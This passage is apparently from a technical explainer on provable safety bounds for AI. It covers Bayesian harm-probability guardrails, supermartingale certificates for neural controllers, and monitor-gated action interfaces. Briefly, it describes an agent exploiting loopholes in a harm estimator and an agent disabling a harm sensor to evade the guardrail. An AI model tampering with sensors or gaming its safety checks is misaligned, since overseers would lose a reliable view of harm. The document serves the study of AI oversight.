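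Let w be the current weight on the true theory, p(z) the probability that this theory gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the weighted average of that probability over all theories. Bayes' rule changes w to w · p(z)/m(z). Since observations follow the true theory, the expected value of 1/w after the next one is

$$\sum_{z:\,p(z)>0} p(z)\cdot\frac{m(z)}{w\cdot p(z)} \;=\; \frac1w\sum_{z:\,p(z)>0} m(z) \;\le\; \frac1w.$$

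So 1/w is a supermartingale, meaning its expected next value is never above its current value. A non-negative supermartingale has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight w on the truth never falls below δ times its initial value.

The method ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial weight, the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it stays, the highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true harm probability.

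The earlier theories have weights 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and harm probabilities 0.001, 0.2 and 0.5. If the true theory started with weight 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the guarantee requires α to be below 0.0005. All three theories then stay, and the bound is 0.5. Raising α to 0.05 lowers the bound to 0.2, and raising it to 0.1 lowers the bound to 0.001, but the guarantee no longer holds at either value.

The theorem assumes that the list of theories is countable and includes the true theory with a positive initial weight, and that the weights are calculated exactly. But it needs no invariant and no single agreed model. A program proof covers every run of its model, while this bound can fail with probability δ even if all the theorem's assumptions are true.

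The paper tests the method on a game with ten possible actions and 1,024 candidate reward rules. An action whose reward exceeds a threshold causes harm and ends the game. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a limit. With a small α, it blocked almost everything, so there was little harm or reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and the game often ended in harm. Values in between performed much like a guardrail that averages over the candidate rules. A 95% guarantee would need α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the very cautious end of the range.

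Even a guardrail given the true rule allowed frequent harm when the limit was 0.1 per action. Over 25 actions, each with a harm probability of 0.1, the probability of at least one harm is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. A harm budget for the whole game, like the budget in a privacy filter, would avoid this.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio sees it as an advantage that more computing power improves the estimates even without more data. For realistic problems, though, a neural network would have to produce them. Bengio lists the resulting errors as an unsolved problem, including the possibility that the agent learns to exploit loopholes in the estimator.

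### Who decides what counts as harm

The weights in a harm function can decide whether a policy passes. Suppose a policy breaks a crate with probability 0.1 and hurts a worker with probability 0.001. With a weight of 4 for the crate and 100 for the injury, its expected harm is 0.5, which just meets a limit of 0.5. If the injury has a weight of 1,000 instead, expected harm is 1.4 and the same policy fails.

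Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to set the acceptable risks. Ammann's thesis calls for research on how groups with different preferences could agree on specifications, including bargaining methods that work with incomplete information about what people want. Neither document offers a procedure that a regulator could use now.

Some harms are also hard to define. A specification that forbids a chatbot from giving harmful advice would need a detailed model of what happens after people follow the advice. It could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that neural networks could recognise hard-to-define concepts inside an otherwise logical specification. A proof would then bound what the network labels as harm, even where those labels are wrong.

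*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* examines a related problem, in which the theories "harm has occurred" and "the sensor has recorded harm" make the same predictions as long as the sensor works, so data can't separate them. An agent that disables the sensor would avoid harm only according to the second theory. With high probability, the cautious set keeps both theories until the first failure, so the guardrail can block the first attempt if tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

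### Certificates for neural controllers

Even with an agreed model and harm function, someone has to find the proof. For a neural network that steers a physical system, researchers train a second network to serve as the invariant. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, do this for systems that move continuously under random disturbances. Their certificate V is a function of the state that meets four conditions:

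- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least β in every unsafe state.
- V decreases on average wherever the system is neither unsafe nor at its goal.

The system then reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β.

This is Park induction in another setting. Consider a loop that runs until the system is unsafe or at its goal, with [unsafe] as the post-expectation, and let I = V/β. I is at least 1 in unsafe states and at least 0 at the goal, and elsewhere one step doesn't increase it on average. I is therefore an invariant, and its starting value, which is at most 1/β, bounds the probability of becoming unsafe. An endless run would count as harmless under Park induction, but the strict decrease ensures that the loop ends.

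Suppose a vehicle is x units from the centre of its lane. Each correction brings it one unit closer with probability 2/3 and takes it one unit further away with probability 1/3. It starts at x = 1, the goal is x = 0, and x = 6 is unsafe. Let V = 1.9ˣ⁻¹, which is 1 at the start and about 24.8 at x = 6. Each step multiplies V by (2/3)/1.9 + 1.9/3 ≈ 0.984 on average. Because V decreases on average, the vehicle reaches x = 6 before the goal with probability at most 1/24.8, so it succeeds with probability at least 0.959. The exact probability of success is 62/63, or about 0.984.

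Kong and colleagues divide the state space into cells and calculate how badly V could violate the conditions in each. Training reduces the total violation, and when it reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere. For systems with more dimensions, they check randomly sampled states instead. The table shows some of their results. Geometric Brownian motion is a standard random process whose noise grows with the process's current value.

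| System | Dimensions | Conditions hold | Success probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | everywhere | 0.95 | 14 seconds |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | everywhere | 0.95 | 11 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | everywhere | 0.95 | 71 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | everywhere | 0.95 | 32 hours |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 10 | except in up to 0.13% of states | 0.99994, if they also hold there | 10 seconds |
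| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | everywhere | 0.95 | 23 hours |

For the aircraft's change from near-hover to forward flight, the method trained the controller and its certificate together. The 10-dimensional result is weaker than it looks, because the 0.99994 depends on what happens in the unchecked 0.13%. The networks are also small. The sampling formula implies that the final layer of the 10-dimensional certificate has fewer than 50 adjustable parameters.

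Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, look for certificates in the value functions that reinforcement learning already computes. Suppose a robot reaches its dock with probability 1/2 at each step, stays there, and earns a reward of 1 for every step at the dock. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the value is 10 at the dock and about 8.18 elsewhere. Subtracting the value from 10 gives a difference of 0 at the dock and about 1.82 elsewhere. When the robot is not docked, the expected difference after one more step is about 0.91. The difference therefore decreases on average until the robot docks, which certifies that it docks with probability 1.

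Abate and colleagues prove that this works for a wide class of requirements, under conditions that include a limit on the expected time to reach the rewarded states. Their experiments cover only small grid worlds where they could calculate the values exactly. A learned value function is approximate and would still have to pass the check, and *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) notes that learned certificates are still hard to verify.

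### From five dimensions to a language model

A language model represents each token, usually a word or part of one, as a list of thousands of numbers. The representation of a single token thus has hundreds of times as many dimensions as the largest system in the table with a full guarantee. Large open models also have hundreds of billions of parameters. Dividing a space of this size into cells is infeasible.

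Another difficulty, besides size, is that nobody has equations for a user's replies, whereas Kong and colleagues know the equations of motion for each of their systems. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) concludes that checking a network's outputs is not enough for an agent, because the agent's correctness depends on repeated interaction with the environment and increasingly on the history of that interaction.

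Supporters of formal guarantees acknowledge the gap. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* shares an author with the guaranteed safe AI paper, but calls it an open question whether that programme can succeed. The Singapore Consensus concedes the same limits for frontier models, and also includes proofs about AI-written code and about the software that surrounds or contains a model.

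That suggests leaving the network out of the proof. If an AI model can only request actions from a fixed list, the proof can treat the model as unknown code, as eRHL's adversary rule does. Suppose a model can request ten warehouse trips, and a gate allows careful and fast trips but refuses reckless ones. The expected damage is at most 10 · 0.4 = 4, whichever trips the model chooses. Without the gate, it could be 36. Ammann's thesis describes a similar design with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller.

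There is good evidence that verified software can withstand attack. Ammann cites a project of the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, held up under sustained attack. It is harder to ensure that the interface covers every way the AI can affect the world. This is plausible for a robot with a list of permitted trips, but a chatbot's output is text that people may act on, so a gate would have to judge what the text might lead them to do.

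### Whether the bound is low enough

If each manoeuvre succeeds with a probability of at least 0.95, the probability that at least one of 20 independent manoeuvres fails could be as high as 0.64. The aircraft is probably much safer than that, since every simulated run succeeded and 0.95 was only the target that Kong and colleagues set. But simulations are the kind of evidence the proof was supposed to improve on. To prove a failure probability of at most 1 in 20,000, the limit in the safety case mentioned at the start, V would have to be 20,000 times as high in unsafe states as in initial states, instead of 20 times.

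A comparison bound can be easier to meet, but the choice of baseline matters. Doing nothing is a sensible baseline for an AI system that proposes a new drug trial, but if the system already runs a power grid, doing nothing could cause a blackout. If the blackout counts as 100 units of harm, a controller that causes 60 would pass a test that only requires less harm than doing nothing. The backup controller, or whatever ran the grid before, would be a more demanding baseline.

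Comparisons also depend less on the world model, because anything that affects both policies equally can cancel out. In the earlier eRHL example, a mistake about how often the shared planner chose each route would not have changed the difference of 0.2. This advantage disappears when the new policy enters situations that the old one never faced, because errors in modelling those situations affect only the new policy's expected harm.
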